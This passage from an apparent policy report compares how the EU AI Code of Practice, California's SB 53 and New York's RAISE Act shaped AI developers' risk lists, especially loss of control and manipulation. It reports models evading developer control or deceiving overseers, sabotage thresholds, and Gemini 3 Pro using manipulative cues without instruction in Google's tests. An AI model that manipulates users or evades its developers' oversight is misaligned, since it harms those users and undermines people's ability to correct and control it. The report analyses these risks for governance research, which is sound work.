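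The deadline depends on when Meta placed each model on the EU market. The earlier Llama models would have until 2 August 2027 under the transitional rules described in *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines. Muse Spark is too recent for that extension. If Meta offers it in the EU and it falls within the systemic-risk class, the AI Office has been able to demand this evidence since August 2026.

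## Which risks belong on the list

The Code's drafters began with six named risks in November 2024 and ended with four in July 2025. They merged automated AI research into loss of control and turned large-scale discrimination into a risk that companies only have to consider. They kept manipulation in every version, although OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework during the drafting.

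Some digital rights advocates found the list too narrow because it left out discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights. OpenAI signed the Code but makes the best case that the list is too broad, arguing that manipulation should mostly be handled through controls after a model's release.

### From six risks to four

The Code's first draft listed cyberattacks, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The entry on manipulation was very broad. It covered mass disinformation, loss of trust in the media and "oversimplification of knowledge", according to Perkins Coie, another law firm.

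Participants then had about two weeks to comment. In its survey form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the EU AI Office asked which risks to add and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and limited each answer to 500 characters. The drafters received 354 responses. They published a second draft on 19 December, according to the European Commission.

The table shows what happened to each risk.

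| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyber offence | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as "loss of human oversight" | Named | Named |
| Manipulation | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Automated AI research | Named | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
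| Large-scale discrimination | Named | Named, if illegal | Optional | An example to consider in the open search |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated research into loss of control. It explained some of its other changes to the list but not this one. The drafters probably merged the two risks because they overlap. They feared that automated research would produce powerful new models unpredictably, which is one way for people to lose control of AI.

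A drawback of merging automated research into loss of control is that signatories no longer have to give it a separate tier, and could write loss-of-control tiers that barely cover it. Automated research was one of the three most common concerns in METR's March 2025 survey, so many developers' own lists include a risk that the Code does not list separately.

The second draft listed illegal discrimination as a systemic risk if it arose from a model's own tendencies rather than intentional misuse, for instance when many organisations used the model to make important decisions about people. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved non-discrimination to a separate list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with privacy, the environment and democratic processes.

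The final text is a little firmer. Signatories "will draw upon" examples such as non-discrimination when they compile their candidate risks. The drafters also added a source of risk, capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". But a company has to analyse discrimination in depth only if it first decides the risk is systemic.

Manipulation stayed on the list, but the drafters kept changing its definition. In the second draft, the definition focused on election interference and distorted public debate. In the third, it focused on causing people to take harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken, and it included large-scale fraud. The final definition returns to the beliefs and behaviour of whole populations. It still covers high-stakes decision-makers, as the third draft did, but no longer mentions fraud. These changes suggest that manipulation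 was a less settled category than CBRN or cyber offence, whose definitions changed much less.

### The drafters' case for these four

The drafters rely mainly on the Act's definition, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs call this requirement the "core component" of the definition. They want the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

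This explains why a serious harm can be left off the list. A small, old model can give biased advice about job applicants, but it probably can't find and exploit an unknown flaw in a power company's network or guide a novice through making a pathogen.

Another argument for leaving discrimination off the list is that other laws cover it. In the third draft, the drafters call some of the risks they removed "serious" but consider them better addressed by the AI Act's rules on AI systems and by three other EU laws. These are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers the largest digital companies.

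The drafters also appeal to international practice. For the second draft, they asked whether major international documents recognised a risk, and named four examples:

- the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers;
- the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety;
- an interim report by a United Nations advisory body;
- an assessment by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

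Two further practical tests required that a model provider be able to assess the risk meaningfully and that existing work show that someone could assess at least parts of it. The third draft dropped all three practical tests because they might change over time or depend on a company's circumstances. The final version says only that the list takes "international approaches" into account.

The drafters' answer to anyone who wants a longer list is to have developers search for systemic risks beyond those listed. They wrote in the third draft that they wanted to avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set" of risks while so much was uncertain.

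The AI Office questioned whether the list belonged in the Code at all. In a note in the second draft, it pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign, so the list might fit better in the Office's own guidelines. If the drafters had moved it there, Meta, which didn't sign, would have had more reason to address all four risks.

### The case that the list is too narrow

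The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, set out the opposing view in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (March 2025). Some of its criticisms of that draft don't fully apply to the final text, but the main one does, because discrimination and privacy are still not among the named risks.

CDT thinks the drafters misread the Act. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A model used in thousands of products can spread an old problem further than before, even if it has no new abilities. CDT therefore wants the drafters to consider the scale of a model's effects rather than whether each risk comes from a novel ability.

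The wording of the definition supports the drafters here. It requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and then gives reach and harm to fundamental rights as reasons why its impact might be significant, so a risk can't qualify on reach alone. CDT has a stronger argument in Recital 110, a passage in the Act's introduction that mentions harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. The final chapter cites the same recital as part of the basis for its four risks. The drafters' appeal to international practice doesn't justify leaving discrimination out, because the recital presents it as a risk that international approaches have identified.

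CDT also argues that discrimination would pass the drafters' own test. It cites research that found larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against people who use it. If that pattern holds for current models, this form of discrimination grows with capability. The drafters could reply that a risk that grows with capability isn't necessarily specific to the most capable models. That would be a fair reply, but it would also apply to phishing and propaganda, which weaker models can produce too.

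CDT is most persuasive on the other laws. Take a firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants and runs it on another company's model. The model gives lower scores to people who write in a particular dialect. By CDT's account, each of the laws that the drafters mention could miss the problem:

- **The Act's rules on AI systems.** The firm has full duties only if the Act classes its tool as high-risk. Even then, it has to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information, and it can't retrain the model.
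- **GDPR.** Regulators decide case by case whether a model itself falls under the law, and the methods they suggest for protecting personal data are optional.
- **DSA.** The duty to assess risks to fundamental rights applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **DMA.** It applies only to designated companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

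A model's developer is in the best position to find and reduce the model's bias, but under the final Code it can decide that the risk isn't systemic and do nothing more about it. A firm using a tool built on the model could still test the tool, correct its scores or choose another model. But the firm would have little information to work with, because the third draft did not require developers to tell their customers how they had checked their data for bias.

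The drafters' case for leaving some harms to other laws has become weaker since 2025. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were supposed to cover many of the harms omitted from the Code's list, so the list is in effect before those rules are.

CDT predicted that companies would neglect any risk that was optional. The third draft required an "unacceptable" tier only for the named risks, and outside assessors had to examine only the risks that a company had already identified. (CDT also claimed that the third draft left out environmental risk altogether. This is wrong, since the draft lists it among the optional risks.)

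The frameworks that Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have published are consistent with this prediction. None of them adds discrimination, privacy or any other social harm from the Code's examples. The companies may have considered these harms and rejected them for good reasons, or included them in confidential documents. The AI Office could help settle this by publishing an anonymous summary of the extra risks that signatories have identified. If there are almost none, the open search isn't working as the drafters said it would.

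### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

The original version of OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, had four levels for persuasion. At the highest, a model could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* came out on 15 April 2025, about three months before the final Code. It tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's criteria for including a risk closely resemble Meta's, but also require that the risk be measurable.

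OpenAI's stated reason was that the framework covers severe harms as the company defines them, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI said it would handle them in three other ways:

- through its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave;
- by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying;
- by investigating misuse, including covert influence operations.

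Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that experts were divided over the change. Some praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing a clearer document, while others criticised the company for removing persuasion from its list of risks.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the widely read AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued against removing persuasion. He agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but he thinks this argument fails at the top of OpenAI's old scale, because a society can't easily defend itself against a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. He also reports that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, generated an evaluation of the company's argument that included a recommendation to restore persuasion as at least a "research category", OpenAI's label for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet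 its criteria.

Making persuasion a research category seems a reasonable middle course. OpenAI already used that label for long-range autonomy, sandbagging, and nuclear and radiological risks, among others. Adding persuasion would have committed the company to working on ways to measure it without requiring a threshold immediately. The research categories were meant for risks that nobody yet knows how to test for, which is the usual objection to tracking a risk too early.

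### Where OpenAI covers manipulation now

OpenAI signed the Code in summer 2025 and so agreed to assess harmful manipulation. It didn't put persuasion back into the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets the Code and California's law on advanced AI. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

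OpenAI's own list leaves out manipulation, but the list it keeps for regulators includes all four of the Code's risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Unlike the Code, the framework doesn't mention beliefs in the quoted phrase or refer to high-stakes decision-makers.

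OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, and has a table of three tiers for each. For manipulation it has only a short paragraph, in which it calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is new. It adds that system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, may suit these risks better than testing a model before release.

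OpenAI's main reason for not publishing tiers for manipulation must be its view that manipulation depends on how people use a model. The newness of the field can't fully explain the omission. OpenAI also calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, but it still published them, and its first Preparedness Framework included levels for persuasion.

OpenAI's lists may change again. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The reported reasons concern cybersecurity and a breach by one of its models, so there is no particular reason to expect OpenAI to add persuasion back.

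### Does manipulation belong at deployment level?

OpenAI's argument has some merit. An influence operation needs accounts, an audience and a way to reach it, and a persuasive model supplies none of these. The ability to persuade can also help a charity write a fundraising letter or a doctor encourage a patient to stop smoking. A test before release can show that a model changes people's minds, but not whether someone will use it to run 10,000 fake accounts. A company that monitors its own service has a better chance of noticing those accounts.

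But the risk from cyber offence also depends on how a model is deployed. An attack needs a target with weak defences, and security staff use the same skills as attackers to protect their systems. OpenAI still tests for cyber capabilities before release and sets three tiers for them. If dependence on context were enough reason to leave out tiers, it would apply to cyber offence too.

A developer also needs to know how persuasive its model is to decide how closely to monitor its use. Existing controls may be enough if a new model is no more persuasive than the last one, but the developer might want stricter limits on political use from the first day if the model is much more persuasive. Without a test, the developer would learn how persuasive the model is only from what happened after release.

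Monitoring has gaps, too. It works poorly for models that people download and run themselves. A search for coordinated campaigns could miss a single long conversation with a minister's adviser, or a model that manipulates people without any user asking it to, a possibility that the third draft explicitly included.

The Code allows developers to use both methods. Signatories have to monitor their models after release, and the chapter's recitals say that an assessment should take account of the software into which a model may be built. The drafters anticipated part of OpenAI's objection in the second draft, writing that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it. Manipulation may be such a case, with the developer measuring a model's ability to manipulate people, and platforms, election authorities and the developer's own investigators dealing with the misuse.

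OpenAI combines methods in this way for other dangers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that system-level controls become more important as a model gains wider access. It describes evaluations of the model and its safeguards at every stage, with a safety review before each step. The company's argument is therefore a good reason to add monitoring, but it gives much weaker support for leaving out a manipulation tier.

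OpenAI could strengthen its case with evidence from real campaigns if its investigators compared influence operations that used models of different persuasive ability. If success depended almost entirely on the number of accounts and the size of the audience, a developer would learn little about the danger from tests before release. Such tests would be worth running if operations with more persuasive models changed more minds at the same reach.

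### Applying the arguments consistently

The drafters moved discrimination off the list partly because other laws cover it. By the same reasoning, manipulation could have come off too, because the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The third draft's definition of manipulation even referred to the Commission's guidelines on that ban.

The drafters can answer that a ban on certain systems doesn't reveal how persuasive the underlying model is. CDT can make the same argument about discrimination, because rules on hiring tools don't reveal how biased the underlying model is. The existence of other laws therefore can't explain why manipulation is on the list and discrimination isn't. The reason must be that, of the two, only manipulation depends on advanced capabilities.

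Developers could test whether the drafters were right to name manipulation but not discrimination by giving the same persuasion experiments and bias tests to several generations of models, from small old ones to the newest. If persuasive ability rose sharply with general capability while bias stayed level or fell, the drafters' choice would be justified. If both rose, there would be a good case for naming discrimination as the fifth risk. If persuasive ability hardly rose, it would be hard to defend treating manipulation as a risk specific to frontier models.

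OpenAI's argument would also keep discrimination off the list, since a biased model does most of its harm once an employer or a bank relies on it. CDT's example shows the danger of waiting until deployment to address such risks. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and can watch for misuse there, but a small firm that builds on someone else's model often lacks the information and the means to correct that model. The extent to which a risk can safely be left to deployment depends on who controls the product, and a single rule for all providers can't easily reflect that.

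CDT's position also has difficulties. Naming a risk in the Code leads to measurable tiers, outside tests and a separate analysis for each new model. If the Code named every harm to fundamental rights, companies might spend less effort on each. Many of these harms also have no obvious level of capability at which they become unacceptable. When the AI Office next reviews the Code, it could require companies to assess discrimination but let them set a maximum rate of biased decisions in a standard test instead of a capability tier.

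## Whether the Code or something else widened the lists

In early July 2025, no safety framework from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Meta listed manipulation as a risk. A year later, five of the six companies that had signed at least the Code's safety chapter listed it in a published document. Amazon, the sixth, did not, and neither did Meta, which had refused to sign the Code.

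This pattern suggests that the Code had an effect, but developers had other reasons to revise their lists, and California and New York also passed laws on advanced AI in the same period. These laws help separate the causes because they cover loss of control but not manipulation.

### The lists before and after the Code

Each cell in the table gives the position before July 2025, then that in the latest version found. "Partly" means a company listed only some CBRN weapons or, for loss of control, only related dangers such as automated AI research. "Separate" means the company names the risk in full only in a second document, written to meet legal requirements.

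| Developer | Signed | Versions compared | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | All chapters | February 2025; February 2026 | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | Partly → yes | No → yes |
| Amazon | All chapters | February 2025; no later version found | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | Partly → partly | No → no |
| Google | All chapters | As of March 2025; September 2025 | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | Partly → partly | No → yes |
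| OpenAI | All chapters | April 2025; May 2026 | Partly → separate | Yes → yes | Partly → separate | No → separate |
| Anthropic | All chapters | May 2025; July 2026 | Yes → separate | No → separate | Partly → separate | No → separate |
| xAI | Safety chapter | February 2025; June 2026 | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | No → yes |
| Meta | None | February 2025; April 2026 | Partly → partly | Yes → yes | No → yes | No → no |

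The entry for Anthropic on cyber offence is debatable. METR credited the company's May 2025 policy with covering cyber operations, though its survey two months earlier had not given Anthropic that credit. But the May version only amended a footnote, according to Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026). In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) still listed thresholds only for CBRN weapons and AI research, and included cybersecurity among the other subjects it studied, so METR probably read much the same policy more generously the second time.

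Both signatories and Meta, which did not sign the Code, added loss of control to their lists of risks, but only signatories added manipulation. The American laws may explain the difference.

### What California's law covers

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" if they have annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

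AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, including the definition that xAI adopted in December 2025. The definition covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, and does at least one of the following: gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

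Evading control is a form of loss of control, which other parts of the law also address. In its findings, the legislature lists loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks. A developer's framework must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight while the developer is using it internally. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

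The law doesn't mention manipulation, and most cases of it would fall outside the definition even if people died. Suppose an activist group uses a model to hold long private conversations with a million people during an epidemic. The model persuades many of them to refuse a vaccine, and several hundred die. That is enough deaths to qualify, though a court might not treat them as a single incident. But the model hasn't helped to make a weapon, escaped anyone's control or committed one of the listed crimes, and the group's staff are supervising it.

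SB 53 covers manipulation when it is a means to another risk on its list. A model that ran a billion-dollar fraud without supervision would meet the definition. So would a model that deceived its developer's staff to avoid being shut down, if the resulting harm was large enough. In neither case would a company have to assess whether its model can shift a population's beliefs.

### What New York's law covers

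New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The law then used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers introduced an amendment on 6 January 2026, and the governor signed it on 27 March. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act therefore covers loss of control but not manipulation.

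The table lists these laws alongside the Code. The dates for New York come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 |
| In effect | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
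| Loss of control | Named | Covered as a model evading control | Same as SB 53 |
| Manipulation | Named | Only as a means to a listed harm | Same as SB 53 |

A company that adds loss of control to its list could be responding to the Code or to either American law. Neither American law requires companies to list manipulation, so the Code is the more likely reason for adding it.

California may have affected how much of these lists the public can see. The Code requires little publication, but California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the framework itself, with limited redactions, and to publicly justify any material change within 30 days. Microsoft's promise to publish material revisions within 30 days matches that deadline. If a company writes one document for both regulators, SB 53 would require it to publish even an entry on manipulation that it wrote because of the EU.

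### Microsoft and Meta compared

Microsoft added manipulation and loss of control to its list in February 2026, in an update whose changelog names the Code and both American laws. Of those three, only the Code gave Microsoft a specific reason to add manipulation. SB 53 alone would have been enough reason to add loss of control. Microsoft's older entry on advanced autonomy didn't cover a model that evades its developer's control.

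Microsoft's use of the Code's wording for loss of control shows where the definition came from, but is weaker evidence of why Microsoft added the risk. California's SB 53 doesn't explain what "evading the control" of a developer means, so a company adding the risk to comply with SB 53 could reasonably have borrowed the EU's fuller definition.

Meta's case suggests that California's SB 53 helped widen the lists. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework, dated 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out and four days before Meta refused to sign it. In December 2025, METR still found only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks in Meta's framework. Meta added loss of control the following April, three months after SB 53 took effect.

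Meta probably needed an entry on loss of control to comply with California's law, because its revenue is far above the law's threshold and its framework covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The AI Act's general duty to assess systemic risks also applied to Meta, even though it refused to sign the Code. Meta may still have used the Code as a reference, since its definition of loss of control resembles the Code's.

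Meta added the risk that all three sets of rules cover but left out manipulation, which only the Code names. We would expect this if the Code were the main reason developers add manipulation to their lists. But Meta's criteria, which predate the final Code, already excluded most slow forms of manipulation, so Meta might have left it out even if it had signed the Code.

### Anthropic's two documents

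Anthropic signed the whole Code but keeps its legal duties separate from its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, seven months after the Code came out, and could have added all four risks then.

It didn't. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 2 April, has thresholds in three areas:

- **Chemical and biological weapons.** The lower threshold, as in Anthropic's earlier policy, concerns help for people with basic technical training. A model reaches the higher one if it helps expert-backed teams to cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.
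- **Sabotage.** A model reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily and it has enough access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** Anthropic focuses on AI research for now. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as met if progress in AI doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation.

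The sabotage threshold covers part of what the Code calls loss of control. The list doesn't cover manipulation of the public and has no separate threshold for cyber offence. It also no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which the 2025 policy covered. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, and the transparency page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 23 July still describes thresholds in the same three areas.

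Anthropic says in the policy that it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than "address every obligation we face". Anthropic uses separate documents where a law requires more or something different, and a footnote gives SB 53 as an example.

The main separate document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025. In its announcement, the company said the framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the company's transparency page listed harmful manipulation as well.

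The announcement was about the Californian law, so Anthropic may have left manipulation out of that summary even though the document included it. If Anthropic added manipulation later, it did what xAI did, which was to write a framework for California first and add manipulation afterwards.

The compliance framework covers California's requirements. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, it said that its public documents, including this framework, also address the requirements of the RAISE Act and the EU's codes of practice.

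Anthropic's recommendations to governments give some idea of which risks it would list without the Code. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would require developers to test their most capable models for four categories of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists them as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. Anthropic includes manipulation only in the document it wrote for regulators, not in this proposal or its voluntary policy. OpenAI did much the same, dropping persuasion from its main framework in April 2025 and listing manipulation a year later in a document about compliance.

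These two cases are good evidence that regulation caused the companies to add manipulation, because each left it out where it had a free choice. Someone who read only the two main policies, however, would conclude that the Code had added nothing on manipulation at either company.

A separate document isn't necessarily a weaker commitment. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and forbids materially misleading statements about its compliance, whereas a company can rewrite a voluntary policy as it likes. It is less clear whether these requirements extend to manipulation, because the law defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

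Separate paperwork may also make little difference to the models themselves. CSET argues that companies are unlikely to build different models for different jurisdictions because training is so expensive. If Anthropic tests a model for manipulation because of the EU and then adds a safeguard, users elsewhere may get it too.

### Explanations other than regulation

Many of these frameworks exist because of the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and Microsoft still says that its framework originated there. But the commitments can't easily explain why the lists later widened. They stayed the same from 2024 to 2026, and nearly all the lists that companies wrote under them in early 2025 left out manipulation.

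Companies also copy each other. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Google added manipulation in September 2025, before the other companies in the table, so some of them may have followed its example. That would not explain Google's own decision. Its new version is dated 22 September, a week before California enacted SB 53. At that time, the Code was the only one of the three sets of rules in final form.

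The Code's list could also have reached companies indirectly, through other documents. METR's template, which anyone may reuse, includes all four risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the four risks alongside what developers do to identify risks, which gives companies a reason to avoid an obvious gap.

Company frameworks have also influenced regulation, serving as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Most developers already covered CBRN and cyber offence before the Code named them, so we can infer almost nothing about the Code's effect from their presence on today's lists.

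The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, may also have influenced the lists. It has published a technical report on risk taxonomy and thresholds for safety frameworks. A shared taxonomy, or way of sorting dangers into categories, could lead several companies to add the same risk at about the same time even if no law required it. Microsoft says in its 2026 framework that it draws on the Forum's reports, including this one.

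Microsoft mentions the taxonomy only in a general passage on learning from others, though, and its changelog introduces the new risks with the three sets of rules. Its entries for loss of control and manipulation have no thresholds, which would be a little odd if it had taken them from a report about thresholds. Anthropic's role in the Forum didn't lead it to put manipulation in its voluntary policy. The taxonomy may have affected how companies describe their risks, but there is little sign that it made them add manipulation.

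More capable models better explain why loss of control was added to the lists. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and two weeks later it released the rewritten policy. Anthropic had a practical reason to pay more attention to this danger, whatever the law required, and Meta may have had a similar one.

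Improved model capabilities explain the additions on manipulation less well. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework while its models were improving, and Anthropic left manipulation out of its policy through a complete rewrite and several revisions. If these companies had concluded from their models' progress that manipulation was a catastrophic risk, they would probably have put it in their main policies.

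The agent incidents of 2026 mostly came to light too late to explain the wider lists. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published the versions in the table before OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its main framework. The incidents also concerned hacking and control, so they could prompt companies to strengthen those parts of their frameworks but would give them little reason to add manipulation.

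### How far the comparison can go

The seven companies in the table are too few for a statistical test, and Meta is the only one that signed no part of the Code. METR's December 2025 survey covers four other non-signatories, none of which had newly added manipulation to their lists by then. Google was the only signatory that had, so the survey came too early to show a difference between the groups.

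The companies also chose whether to sign. A developer already willing to assess manipulation would have found the Code easier to accept, and might have added the risk anyway. None of the six signatories covered manipulation just before the Code, which counts against this explanation, but some may already have planned to. xAI is the least likely to have signed out of general sympathy for the Code, because it attacked much of it on the day it agreed to the safety chapter.

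Amazon and Cohere show that signing the Code isn't enough by itself to change a developer's public list. Cohere, a smaller developer, signed all three chapters, but in December 2025 its framework still covered malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and had no entry for CBRN, loss of control or manipulation. Neither company is known to have a model in the systemic-risk class, so the Code's effect may depend on whether a signatory has one.

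The timing makes it especially hard to tell what caused the additions on loss of control. The Code, SB 53 and the first version of the RAISE Act all became final within about five months, and most of the revised frameworks followed in the next seven months. A company's lawyers would probably have reviewed all three together. Even for manipulation, the Code alone may not have been enough, since xAI's late addition suggests that approaching enforcement also played a part.

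## Whether a named risk is given thresholds and tests

Adding a risk to a framework takes very little effort. It changes what a company does only if the company also sets a threshold for the risk, tests its models against that threshold, and lets the results affect whether it releases a model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has taken all three steps for harmful manipulation, though it doesn't publish the test score that would trigger action. The other three developers below have done less on manipulation, and Meta has done more on loss of control than might be expected, given that it refused to sign the Code.

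| Developer | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Levels and tests since 2025; rules for release since April 2026 | Level, tests and rules for release since 2025 |
| xAI | Named and tested; its one numerical limit disappeared in June 2026 | Tested by April 2026, named in the framework in June 2026; no published threshold |
| Microsoft | Named in February 2026; no published threshold | Named in February 2026; no published threshold |
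| Meta | Named, with tests and rules for release, since April 2026 | Not named |

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google added manipulation as a risk in version 3.0 of its framework, about ten weeks after the Code came out. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI.

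Nobody could apply this definition from its wording alone, because it doesn't define which contexts are high-stakes, how big a change is substantial, or how much harm is severe. Google therefore also sets an "alert threshold", an earlier warning that a model might reach the level before its next full assessment. Google compares test results with this threshold but doesn't publish the figure.

Google recommended fairly light security against theft for a model at this level, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Meta and OpenAI use similar reasoning to keep manipulation out of their main frameworks. Google kept manipulation on its list of risks and used this reasoning only to decide how much security to recommend.

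Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, published on 17 April, keeps the definition of the manipulation level word for word and still calls the level "exploratory" and the research "nascent". It does recommend stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also introduces "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these for CBRN and for a model's ability to evade oversight, but not for manipulation, which still has a single level.

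### How Google tests for manipulation

When the new level came out, a Google DeepMind representative said the company had developed new evaluations that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind published the first detailed results that November in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

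The main test measured whether the model could change people's minds. Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a particular position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments about the topic. Google measured the strength of each person's opinion before and after, then checked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

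Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both had more effect than the flashcards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and Google DeepMind said the results did not come near the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) later reported that the largest odds ratio for a change of belief was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This ratio compares the odds that chatbot users changed their minds with the odds that flashcard readers did. For example, if 20 in 100 flashcard readers had changed their minds, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47 in 100 chatbot users did.

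Readers can't tell how worrying this seemingly large effect is without knowing the alert threshold. A result of 3.6 would be a near miss if the threshold were 4 but unremarkable if it were 20. Flashcards are also a weak baseline, because a political campaign could already send a trained person to talk to voters.

A separate test measured how often Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeded. In simulated conversations, the model advised another chatbot playing a user who had to make a decision. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. Google found no evidence that this made the model more effective.

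The increase could not have counted against the model the way a high success rate could. Google's level concerns people who deliberately misuse a model, so the company relies mainly on the test of effectiveness to decide whether a model has reached it. The Code's definition of manipulation isn't limited to misuse, so a model that manipulated users without being asked to could pose the risk the Code describes without reaching Google's level.

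Google DeepMind (2026) published research in March that also separates a chatbot's success at steering people from its tendency to do so. The study randomly assigns people to use either no AI or a chatbot that steers them explicitly or less explicitly.

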